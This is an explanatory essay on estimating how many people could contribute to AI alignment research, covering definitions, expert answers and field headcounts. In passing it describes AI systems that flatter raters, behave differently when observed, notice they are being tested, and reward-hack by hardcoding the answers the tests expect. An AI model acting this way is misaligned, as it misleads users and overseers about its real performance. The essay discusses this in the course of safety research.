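# How many people could contribute to AI alignment, and why the question has no single answer

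## What the question asks, and what it leaves open

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons nobody intended. For example, a chatbot may learn to flatter users because the people rating its answers preferred ones that agreed with them. Researchers also worry that a far more capable system could behave well when it is observed and differently when it is not.

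Technical AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, and it includes alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides it into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Its glossary distinguishes alignment (making or changing a system so that it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values) from control (watching a finished system and stepping in when it goes wrong). A filter that catches a chatbot's dangerous answers before they reach the user therefore counts as technical AI safety but not as alignment. The paper leaves out policy research and warns that other authors define the same terms differently. Most published counts of people cover technical AI safety as a whole, so they can include people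 who do not work on alignment.

People who fund, teach or recruit for AI alignment often ask how many of the world's most capable people could make a useful contribution. The question is hard to answer partly because alignment work includes jobs that have little in common.

### What the work consists of

Theorists reason about systems that may not exist yet. They spend much of their time proving theorems and building mathematical frameworks, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One open problem on its reading list is called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The model's internal calculations may register the theft, but if it learned from human judgments, it may answer that the diamond is safe, as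 a fooled human would. The theorist proposes a training method meant to draw out the true answer, then looks for a case in which the method fails.

Experimenters work on models that already exist. Bengio and colleagues recount that when Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. A natural next experiment would remove the cues that reveal a test, one at a time, and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

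Engineering can be just as hard without requiring a new idea about alignment. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) gave consulting firms three days to extend an existing "unlearning" algorithm, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model. The firms had to write code that applied the algorithm to one slice of the data after another, and connect that code to the researchers' evaluation software.

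Someone also has to set a direction, which means choosing a problem and turning it into projects that others can carry out. That person might decide whether unlearning is worth three days of work or three years. They might also choose between trying to make a model trustworthy and assuming it is not, then designing safeguards that would work anyway. A research lead who chooses safeguards must still decide what the first experiment is. Schons and colleagues found that even highly competent firms preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, set the direction.

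Some people mostly make others more productive. In 2024, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 senior figures. From those interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues outlined three types of worker. Connectors have original ideas that join theory to experiment, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. A good Amplifier may never produce a result of their own, so the count depends on whether we choose to include such people as contributors to alignment.

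### Why people want the number

Funders want an estimate of how many people could contribute because money may arrive faster than people can use it. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of donations to the field, puts the funding target for 2028 at 31 times the 2025 level of $0.22 billion, but puts the amount the field could responsibly spend at only about four times the 2025 level. The number of people who could do the work, and how soon they could do it, will determine how much of that gap donors could close by hiring.

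Recruiters have to decide whether to spend money on teaching many people or searching for a few. A broad introductory course makes sense if one strong programmer in ten could contribute, but the money should go on searching if only one in ten thousand could. The entry figures do not settle which is true. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, with many programmes accepting fewer than 3% of applicants. Such a rate could mean that few applicants are good enough, that there are few places, or that the people reading thousands of applications cannot tell which applicants are good enough.

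A worldwide total is a weak guide for someone wondering whether to try alignment work, because evidence about that person quickly outweighs it. 80,000 Hours reports a rough test for research engineers from Google DeepMind's safety team, which anyone considering the role can try: whether they can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

### Four quantities that share a name

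The easiest quantity to find in print is the field headcount, the number of people who already do the work. It is usually given in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates roughly 600 FTE in technical AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, remarked that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Headcounts reflect what employers and donors have paid for so far, and the number of people able to do the work could be far larger.

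A count of people with the needed skills includes people outside the field. Schons and colleagues searched the CVs of consultancy staff for signs of machine-learning research ability, whether or not the person had ever heard of alignment. Such a count includes people who would never want the job and misses people who could learn the skills but have not yet, such as a physics student who has never trained a model.

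The capable pool is everyone who *could* do the work, whether or not they do it now. It includes that physics student if a year of training and a good mentor would be enough. Someone who asked alignment researchers online in 2022 what fraction of people could contribute had roughly this pool in mind.

Most of the people capable of contributing may still not be worth adding at present. Employers care about a person's marginal contribution, meaning what one more person adds to what the others would have done anyway, and that depends on who else is there. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, whose answers suggested that organisations are short of senior people. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even teams with money wait for candidates who need almost no supervision. AI tools may be further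 reducing the demand for juniors. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it, and the organisations expect to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. These are impressions from interviews rather than measurements, but they show how a field can turn away capable people whom it could use if it had more mentors.

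### A notation, and ten invented people

One piece of notation keeps these quantities apart. Let N(b, c) be the number of people whose expected contribution exceeds bar b under conditions c:

N(b, c) = the number of people i for whom E[contribution of i | c] > b

The bar b is the level of contribution a person must reach to be counted. The conditions c are whatever the judge assumes the person has, such as training, a mentor, pay and motivation. E is the expected value, the average over the work's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This matters because research outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone with a one in twenty chance of a result worth 100 points, and otherwise nothing, has an expected contribution of 5 points.

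In a hypothetical example, a judge scores a year of work by each of ten people. One point is the value of a sound, useful experiment that nobody else would have run. The judge gives each person two scores, one for working alone after an introductory course and one for working with a year's training, a salary and a weekly mentor.

| Person | Alone | Trained, paid and mentored |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
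| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Chen | 0 | 2 |
| Dalia | 0 | 3 |
| Emre | 1 | 3 |
| Farah | 0 | 4 |
| Goran | 1 | 5 |
| Hana | 2 | 6 |
| Ivo | 6 | 6 |
| Jun | 8 | 12 |

Counting the people above each bar gives N:

| Bar b | N, alone | N, trained, paid and mentored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

The number of the ten people who could contribute, N, ranges from zero to nine depending on the bar and the conditions, even with each person's ability held fixed. Raising the bar never increases N. The effect of better conditions depends on where the bar is. At a bar of 2, training and mentoring raise N from two to seven, because five people fall just short without this support. At a bar of 5, the same support adds only Hana. So two recruiters could disagree about whether mentoring widens the pool, and each could be right for the bar they have in mind.

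N(b, c) counts people one at a time, as if each could have the conditions c. Suppose the ten share one mentor who has time for two of them. At a bar of 2, the capable pool is still seven, since each of the seven would clear the bar with a mentor. But only Ivo and Jun clear it unaided, and the mentor can help only two more, so at most four can be above the bar at once. This is a small example of the gap between the capable pool and the people worth adding at present.

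A field headcount records what people are doing, so it is not a value of N. A person can hold a research job and still fall below whatever bar is set for contributing. A skills count is somewhere between a headcount and a value of N, because it uses a person's CV as a proxy for what they would contribute, which cannot be observed directly.

The scores in the table also reflect one judge's views. Another judge could agree about what everyone did that year and still score the work differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: systems that reliably carry out their tasks, systems that do not worsen harmful trends in society, and advanced systems that do not take control from humans. In the paper's example of a conflict between these aims, reducing a language model's false statements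 serves reliability and may slow the spread of misinformation, but someone mainly worried about a takeover may see the work as harmful because it makes models more competent without adding any safeguard. If Ivo and Jun both spend the year on that problem, a judge with this worry might score them below zero, and N at a bar of 5 with full support would drop from three to one.

Real counts vary just as widely with the standard used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, collects figures on a related question: how many people have the skills to build advanced AI. David Luan, who led Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, put the number of people he would trust with an enormous computing budget at "sub-150". The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Hugging Face,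 a site where people share AI models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025. The largest figure is more than 50,000 times the smallest, and all of them could be correct.

### Ill-formed, as distinct from uncertain

"How many people could contribute to AI alignment?" is ill-formed because its wording does not specify b, c or the judge. Two people can therefore give very different numbers without disagreeing about any fact. For the invented ten, one person could answer "nine" and another "none" from the same table.

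A clear question can also be very hard to answer. Nobody knows how many people did at least twenty hours of paid technical AI safety research last week, but the question has a factual answer, and payroll records would bring people's estimates closer together. Many questions about the field are partly about facts and partly about definitions. The researcher at 80,000 Hours who estimated the field's size in 2022 wrote that the uncertainty included whether the rules about whom to count were the right ones, and that this part seemed very difficult to reduce. More data can't settle that, because someone has to choose a rule. The need for such a choice is easy to miss when a familiar word is left undefined. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many posts about hiring needs don't define "research", which usually seems to mean technical work but may sometimes include law and policy.

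Suppose a funder puts the number at 500 and a teacher puts it at 500,000. To find out why they disagree, we can ask both to predict what each of the same twenty people would produce in a year with a mentor and a salary. If their predictions match, they have been using different bars or valuing the same work differently, and no study of the twenty would bring their totals together. If their predictions differ, they disagree about what people can achieve with training, and a trial could show who is closer. Even with b, c and the judge all fixed, the worldwide total would stay very uncertain, because almost nobody has ever had the training and the mentor assumed in c.

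## What experts said when asked directly

In early 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had just finished publishing a series of debates about how hard alignment would be. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger (2022) invited readers to question the alignment researchers who took part, and one reader asked what fraction of people "could possibly produce useful alignment work".

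The questioner asked respondents to imagine people who had taken an introductory course, had a good mentor (perhaps one of the researchers in the discussion) and had then committed to the work full time, with funding. People who would need some years of training to get there also counted. The work had to be direct, which included software engineering at Anthropic but not doing a brilliant researcher's grocery shopping.

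In terms of N(b, c), the question specifies most of the conditions c but describes the bar b only as "useful". The questioner also suggested some forms an answer could take: a percentage of the general population, half the people who could get a science or engineering degree at an Ivy League university if they tried, or a tenth of the people who win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Fewer than 70 people have won the medal, so a tenth of them is six or seven people, while one per cent of the world's population is about 80 million. The questioner evidently had little idea where in that range the answer would fall, and noted that some possible answers would imply that most people already in AI safety were not being useful.

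### Christiano's answer: a high bar while help is scarce

Paul Christiano had led the alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a small group working mainly on theory. He called his reply off the cuff and limited it to the kind of theoretical work he was doing at the time.

He guessed that in the long run alignment would resemble other research areas, and that a large, healthy field could use many people. In some kinds of work, a few people would account for much of the total contribution, but researchers would also make each other's work more valuable, and many would have a large marginal effect.

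He thought the short run was different because the field was trying to expand quickly without a good idea of what it should be doing. Researchers were preparing for systems that did not exist yet, so newcomers had no simple way to test whether an idea worked. He thought the bar in the short run would be roughly that a person "would get a tenure-track role at a top university". He added that any judgment of who met it would be very noisy, since the field was looking for different qualities and looking earlier in people's careers.

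Christiano said that the short-run question was mostly about how to use scarce resources such as mentorship and discussion, rather than about who could do useful work in an absolute sense. As in the invented example of ten people sharing one mentor, those who miss out are no less capable than before, and a bar set by scarce mentorship falls as mentoring becomes easier to get.

He also said that many more people could get around the shortage by working independently and taking their own "swings at the problem", which he thought could be quite valuable. He considered this harder and thought fewer people would enjoy it, but it calls on somewhat different skills, such as initiative and the ability to figure things out alone. It might therefore suit some people who would make poor early hires, as well as people who would make excellent hires but whose ability doesn't show in an application. So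 removing the mentor from c changes which people qualify as well as how many.

### Shah's answer: nearly everyone, or most people who could start a PhD

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, began by saying that "possibly produce useful alignment work" is such a low bar that the answer is about 100%, because lots of things are possible. This reading does not fit N(b, c), because someone with a one in a million chance of a useful idea could "possibly" contribute even though their work, on average, wastes the time of whoever has to read it.

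Shah therefore replaced the question with one he could answer: what fraction of people would he want the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for their work "on the current margin"? The fund is a charitable fund that gives grants to individual researchers, among others, and "on the current margin" means with the next money available, given everything it already supports. This is a much higher bar, since a grant to one person is money that someone else does not get.

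He thought that most people who could get into a machine-learning PhD at any university would qualify, assuming they were motivated, well mentored and working full time. He thought a similar number of other people would also qualify, such as strong programmers who are less good at the miscellaneous things that universities select for.

His reason was that the mentors already had useful ideas that "normal science" could advance. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Sharkey (2025) summarises Kuhn's account in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. A new field starts with no agreed theory or body of facts. Researchers then settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Normal science is the puzzle-solving that follows. Puzzles they can't solve pile up until researchers begin to doubt the paradigm, and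 eventually a new one replaces it.

Astronomy has an example of each kind of work. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's laws were right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Observers looked there and found Neptune. The calculation took great skill, but Newton had supplied the rules and the standard of success. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but the same approach failed, and explaining its orbit took Einstein's new theory of gravity.

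An alignment mentor can play Newton's role on a small scale. Suppose the mentor suspects that chatbots learn to flatter because the people rating their answers are in a hurry. A student can train one model on hurried ratings and another on careful ones, then compare how often each agrees with a user's mistake. The student needs to be a competent experimenter but doesn't need to come up with the hypothesis or know why it would matter for more capable systems. Shah's estimate is generous because he was counting people who could do the student's part.

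He then withdrew much of this generous assessment. He said mentorship was scarce in practice and mentors spent their time with the strongest candidates, so the weakest had no mentor and were not worth funding. He and Christiano reached nearly the same conclusion from opposite starting points.

### A commenter's answer: the average engineer at a large technology company

A commenter called mic guessed that the average person able to get a software engineering job at Facebook, Microsoft or Google could do useful direct work, especially after spending some time learning the relevant skills. Mic thought so partly because Anthropic was advertising for experienced engineers who could find their way around unfamiliar code and fix nasty bugs. Mic had also been surprised to get an internship offer from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, having expected a much higher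 bar.

Mic pointed out that the guess assumes these organisations do useful alignment work. It relies on employers to judge who can contribute. An engineer hired to speed up a safety team's experiments would meet that standard, but would contribute nothing if the experiments turned out to be worthless.

### Turning the bars into numbers of people

None of these answers gives a number of people. Official statistics do not directly provide one either, because they count people who enrol or get hired, while the answers are about who could contribute. A few round assumptions can still turn the answers into a rough number, though any of them could be wrong by a factor of about three.

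Christiano's bar gives 15,000 people, assuming that fifty top universities each make ten tenure-track appointments a year across mathematics, physics, statistics and computer science, over a thirty-year span of working ages. Shah's gives 400,000, assuming that 10,000 people a year start a machine-learning PhD worldwide, or 300,000 over thirty years. Taking "most" as two-thirds leaves 200,000 of them, and a similar number of others doubles the total. Mic's gives at least 100,000, assuming that the three companies employ 200,000 engineers, because if the average engineer qualifies, at least the better half do.

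These figures include only people who took each route. Many people who became doctors or accountants could have started a PhD instead, so the last column assumes that ten people were able to take each route for every one who did.

| Answer | Bar b | Conditions c | Took the route | Could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, read literally | Any chance of being useful | As the questioner set them | Does not apply | 5 billion (all working-age people) |
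| Shah, as he chose to answer | Worth a grant now | Motivated, mentored, full time | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Mic | Useful to a safety employer | Some time to learn the skills | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Christiano, short run | Worth a share of scarce mentoring | The field as it was in 2022 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

The multiplier of ten is the least certain number in the table. It moves every estimate except the literal one by the same amount, so it hardly affects how the last three compare.

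Using the lower figures, Shah's literal answer is about 330,000 times Christiano's, a gap of five and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Roughly four of those separate Shah's literal answer from the one he preferred. He gave both answers in the same comment, with the same beliefs about people's abilities, so that part of the gap comes entirely from changing the bar.

The remaining factor of 27 is between Shah and Christiano, whose answers differ in both b and c. Shah assumed that everyone had a mentor, whereas Christiano described a field where few could have one. Christiano was also talking about theory, which has less ready-made work to give a student than experiments do. The two men may not have disagreed about anyone's ability. Christiano's long-run answer, with room for lots of people, is much like Shah's, and his short-run answer fits Shah's remark that mentors go to the strongest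 candidates. But neither judged the other's case. Asking Christiano about an ordinary PhD student with a good mentor and a well-defined experiment could have settled whether they disagreed.

Neither bar measures how many people the field could have taken on at the time. Three years later, McAleese counted roughly 600 full-time equivalents. Even if each had mentored two newcomers, only 1,200 people would have had a mentor, less than a tenth of Christiano's 15,000.

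### What others have said since

Later answers differ more. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, put the level needed to make progress on the core problems at roughly "physics postdoc", meaning a researcher in a temporary post after a doctorate. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has only an undergraduate degree, so he meant the level of skill rather than the certificate. He does not think a doctorate in most other technical subjects, including machine learning, shows comparable skill. He later commented that raw intelligence was not his main reason for choosing physicists. After trying to train people, he had come to think that nothing replaces years of technical study.

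Wentworth spends most of his post explaining why, in his view, so few people in the field work on the problems that matter. He compares the rest to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the stolen diamond. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. A funder counting people with results would include Bob but not Alice, while Wentworth would include neither.

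Wentworth's bar is less exclusive than it sounds. If 5,000 people worldwide start a first physics postdoc each year, that makes 150,000 over thirty years, ten times the figure for Christiano's bar. He is pessimistic about the people the field has recruited, mainly undergraduates from university clubs, but thinks "a decent number" of people elsewhere could make progress.

His evidence for all this is his experience of the people he has met, including those at a theory conference who he thought saw ways into the hard problems. One reviewer of the post objected that much of what he dismisses is researchers sensibly choosing problems that can be solved, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people on the MATS training programme. Another found the diagnosis insightful but doubted that researchers have to aim at "the problem" at all, since people with good taste can do great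 work by following their curiosity. If so, at least some contributors shouldn't be judged by whether they see a way into the core problems.

Holden Karnofsky came close to the opposite conclusion. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had not expected much from the alignment research it funded. He now works at Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said "we should just shovel people into it", though he gave no fraction. He argued that the work used to be conceptual, with no way to tell whether it was succeeding, but that much of it now consists of defined tasks with visible results.

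One of his examples concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. A model asked to write a program, for instance, may type in the answers that the tests look for. Researchers have tried telling the model during training that such tricks are fine, then telling it in real use that they are not, so that training no longer rewards the model for doing something it understands to be forbidden. Karnofsky says this seems to work to some extent. Anyone who can train a model and count how often it uses these tricks can test a variation on the method, which is the sort of normal science Shah had in mind.

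Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, also quotes him as saying that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". Karnofsky was talking about AI risk in general, including policy and security, so the remark is not an estimate for alignment. As he said himself, he is not a neutral judge. He is married to Anthropic's president, and the company hires for this kind of work.

Both men would agree that more people can now produce measurable results, but they disagree about how much those results matter. Karnofsky conceded that training a model to cheat less might only teach it to hide its cheating better, though he thinks today's models are clumsy enough that researchers can partly rule this out. Wentworth complains that easily measured progress attracts people and money whether or not it is relevant to far more capable systems. Bob and thousands like him belong in the count if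 fixes found on current models carry over to those systems. Otherwise, their expected contribution is close to zero, however good they are at the work.

### Whether newcomers can work from written material alone

In 2022, a newcomer could do normal science by talking often to one of the people who had the paradigm in their head. Shah hoped then that within a few years newcomers would be able to learn the paradigms from online writing and work within one on their own. The availability of mentors would then no longer limit how many people could contribute.

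Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, have argued about whether their field has a paradigm. Sharkey says it has always had one, borrowed from neuroscience. For example, researchers noticed that single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, and around 2022 and 2023 they began using an existing technique, sparse dictionary learning, to separate the concepts. The technique had flaws, and researchers published a burst of papers trying to fix them. A capable newcomer could have read those papers and attempted another fix.

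By 2025, however, Sharkey thought the approach was in crisis, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of the "features" it was supposed to find. Tan (2024) had been even more pessimistic in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*. He drew on a thought experiment about a computer chip. Engineers understand the chip completely, but knocking out its parts one at a time, as interpretability researchers do with networks, would not reveal how it is organised. Sharkey allows that whether the field has a paradigm is partly a matter of perspective. Either way, someone learning alone from published papers could spend a year improving a method that its developers are about to give up.

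Written guidance has improved. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published a detailed guide for beginners, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*. A recent graduate starting out alone thanked him for it, then asked how long to spend choosing a research agenda before learning the basics. One comment is weak evidence that beginners want someone else to set the direction, but the consulting firms that Schons and colleagues tried out wanted that too.

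So Shah's hope seems to have been about half fulfilled. A newcomer can learn the methods from written material and use them on a small experiment, but choosing an experiment worth running still usually takes someone more experienced. Karnofsky's optimism does not depend on newcomers making that choice alone, because the improvements he described include having a boss and an organisation that supports what you are trying to do.

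## Counts of people already in the field

80,000 Hours now estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, started from McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 people in technical and policy work, but thought it might be too low because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi does not explain the increase from 1,100 to a few thousand. The larger figure includes people who work on policy or on the misuse of AI, so the number doing alignment research must be smaller.

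Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has used his knowledge of the organisations to put the number of people working on misalignment alone at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster with a strong record, but that these were still unpublished.

The count is far smaller if it includes only people who work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. *PSA*, a short post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that almost nobody does this work. They list the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or working independently, and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They give no total, but McAleese had put the Alignment Research Center at four full-time equivalents (FTE).

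Christiano, whose research idea that centre is pursuing, replied in the comments on *PSA* that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work. He counted research on making today's models honest and on understanding their internal computations, because he expected many of the lessons to carry over to stronger systems.

### How to count a field

Of these figures, only McAleese's comes with a published list that readers can check. He made it in four steps.

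1. He looked for organisations that work on AI safety, using web searches and an AI research tool, and then visited their websites.
2. He guessed how many FTE each one had from its team page, LinkedIn and the research it had published. He called the result for each organisation "an intuitive guess".
3. He recorded when each organisation started and, if it had closed, when it closed. He then added up the FTE of all the organisations active in each year.
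4. He fitted a curve to the yearly totals to estimate how fast the field was growing.

The estimate for September 2025 was 604 technical FTE in 67 active organisations, and another 500 FTE in 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The largest technical entry was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTE. More than half of the technical entries were groups of five people or fewer, for which being off by one or two people is a large error.

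In the fitted curve, technical FTE grows by 21% a year and doubles in a little under four years. McAleese's first count, in 2022, found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. A rise from 300 to 604 technical FTE in three years would be growth of about 26% a year, but part of that rise comes from a longer list of organisations.

### The older figures, and where they came from

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000) were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction. It combined three estimates, each starting from data that others had collected.

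| Starting point | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes some academics | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 | 81 |

He combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312 technical FTE

∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107 governance and strategy FTE

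These add up to about 420, close to the published figure of around 400. An ordinary average would have given 348 technical FTE instead of 312, because it gives more weight to a single high estimate like the one based on Leech's data.

80,000 Hours raised its count from 300 people to 400, and warned that the change reflected a better estimate rather than growth in the field. The new estimate took about two days. The researcher thought more work would be wasted, since the field was very small either way and the difference was unlikely to change anyone's decision. That is reasonable for someone choosing between AI and another cause, but less so for someone deciding how many mentors or training places the field needs.

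When someone asked Leech in 2022, he guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project, but that they amounted to perhaps 350 full-time equivalents. He did not want anyone to treat these figures as authoritative. Still, they show that a count of people can be nearly twice a count of full-time work, even when both cover the same people.

The most quoted comparison from that period is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), which compares 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 "capabilities" researchers, people who make AI more powerful. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, took the 300 from a recent post, evidently McAleese's, and thought it plausible if counted generously. He based the 100,000 on the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021, guessing that the whole field was at least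 three times as large.

The ratio of roughly 300 to one therefore compares people who specialise in safety with nearly everyone in machine learning, including people who use standard methods to sort medical images or predict sales. McAleese thought the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. Aschenbrenner also gave rough figures for the companies building the most advanced systems, where the comparison is more direct. OpenAI had about 7 people working on how to align systems too capable for humans to supervise, out of about 400 staff, a ratio of nearly 60 to one. Anthropic had perhaps 20 to 30 people working on alignment and interpretability, out of somewhat over 100, a ratio of around four or five to one.

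These older figures are less independent than they seem. McAleese's 2022 count is one of the three inputs to the 80,000 Hours estimate and apparently the only basis for Aschenbrenner's 300, so any organisation McAleese missed is probably missing from all three figures.

### What readers found wrong with the 2025 count

Readers quickly found mistakes in McAleese's list after he published it. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. Removing either entry lowers the total by less than 7%.

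Other entries looked too low. One reader was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30), and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the group had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, but it was listed with 10. The same person noticed that many Chinese research groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety.

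Some of the counts were also too high. The non-technical list counted 25 FTE for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

A more serious problem affects the growth rate. McAleese had no record of each organisation's past size, so he assumed it had always been the same as today. Google DeepMind started in 2010 and had 30 safety FTE in 2025, so the model also uses 30 for 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere in 2015, while the model's figure was about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

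An organisation that started with one researcher in 2015 and had ten by 2025 counts as ten throughout under McAleese's rule, so it adds no growth after its first year. The count rises only when a new organisation appears, which probably makes the 21% growth figure too low. A list drawn up in 2025 may also have missed groups that closed years ago, which would make the early counts too low and the growth rate too high. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel.

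Another reader suggested that the capabilities field was growing faster, at perhaps 30 to 40% a year, noting that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Safety work may well be falling behind, but we can't tell by comparing these figures with the 21%, because OpenAI's growth includes people hired after it opened, and McAleese's method leaves such people out of the growth rate for safety.

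One reader also tried to estimate how many people the 2025 count had missed altogether. The 2022 count listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but the 2025 count listed more than 100 for the same year. The reader supposed that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working in the field for years. If this continued, the true total would be 50 to 100% higher than the 2025 count, or about 900 to 1,200 people.

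The conclusion may be right, but the revisions are poor evidence for it. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person. Assuming a constant size instead raises the figure for 2016 even if the list of organisations stays the same. He also added organisations, so some of the revision reflects people he had missed. Running both lists through the same model would show how much.

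### One laboratory under two definitions

Safety staff at the large AI companies are especially hard to count because many employees' work is only partly about safety. McAleese included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from their publications. He acknowledged that this could miss many staff who sometimes work on safety. It could also miss people whose work goes into a product and never appears in a paper.

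This approach gave 15 technical FTE for OpenAI. Six months later, Olson published a much larger estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI, and reportedly two or three were at xAI.

We can put these figures into McAleese's total and leave the other organisations unchanged. His list had 85 technical FTE at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and no entry for xAI.

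| Definition used | OpenAI | All four companies | Technical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow at every company | 15 | 85 | 604 |
| Broad at OpenAI only | 200 | 270 | 789 |
| Broad at all four | 200 | 373 | 892 |

Changing the definition at one company raises the worldwide total by 31%, and changing it at all four raises the total by 48%. Hiring between September 2025 and March 2026 could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI's safety staff are unlikely to have grown thirteenfold in six months.

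The broad figure may not be the better one. Mentat notes that the column did not define a safety role, and that alignment research, policy, and trust and safety (handling abuse by users) are different jobs. OpenAI's 200 could include people who build filters, which is technical AI safety but not alignment, and people who review harassment complaints, which is neither. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell how many of the 200 belong in a technical total, let alone how many work on alignment.

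### Relevant work without the label

Universities pose a similar problem, but there is no payroll to start from. McAleese said that his count would leave out a professor who spends half the week testing language models on standard benchmarks and the other half on ways to make them follow instructions more reliably. Others may work almost entirely on AI safety without using the term or belonging to an organisation that uses it. The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI who corrected its entry thought these omissions outweighed any overcounting of staff at safety organisations who do other work.

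Machine-learning researchers who spend a small part of their time on relevant work could add a very large amount to the count. If there are 100,000 machine-learning researchers, as Aschenbrenner guessed, and they spend an average of 1% of their time on relevant work, they add 1,000 full-time equivalents (FTE), more than McAleese's entire technical total. At 0.1%, they add only 100. Nobody knows the real share, and it depends on what counts as relevant. 80,000 Hours adapted Leech's estimate, which tries to include such academics, and got a 90% confidence interval of 125 to 1,848 FTE for technical work.

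Asking people whether they work on AI safety would help only a little. Some would say yes because the label attracts funding, and others would say no because they dislike its association with predictions of human extinction. A more reliable method would be to take a random sample of machine-learning papers and have several judges decide, without seeing the authors' names or affiliations, which ones help with alignment. The judges would still disagree about some papers, but researchers could measure how much.

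### Does a small field need more people?

People usually quote these counts to argue that the field needs more workers. Qureshi compares the few thousand people working on the risks of advanced AI with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The conclusion is that AI risk is neglected, so each additional person can make a bigger difference.

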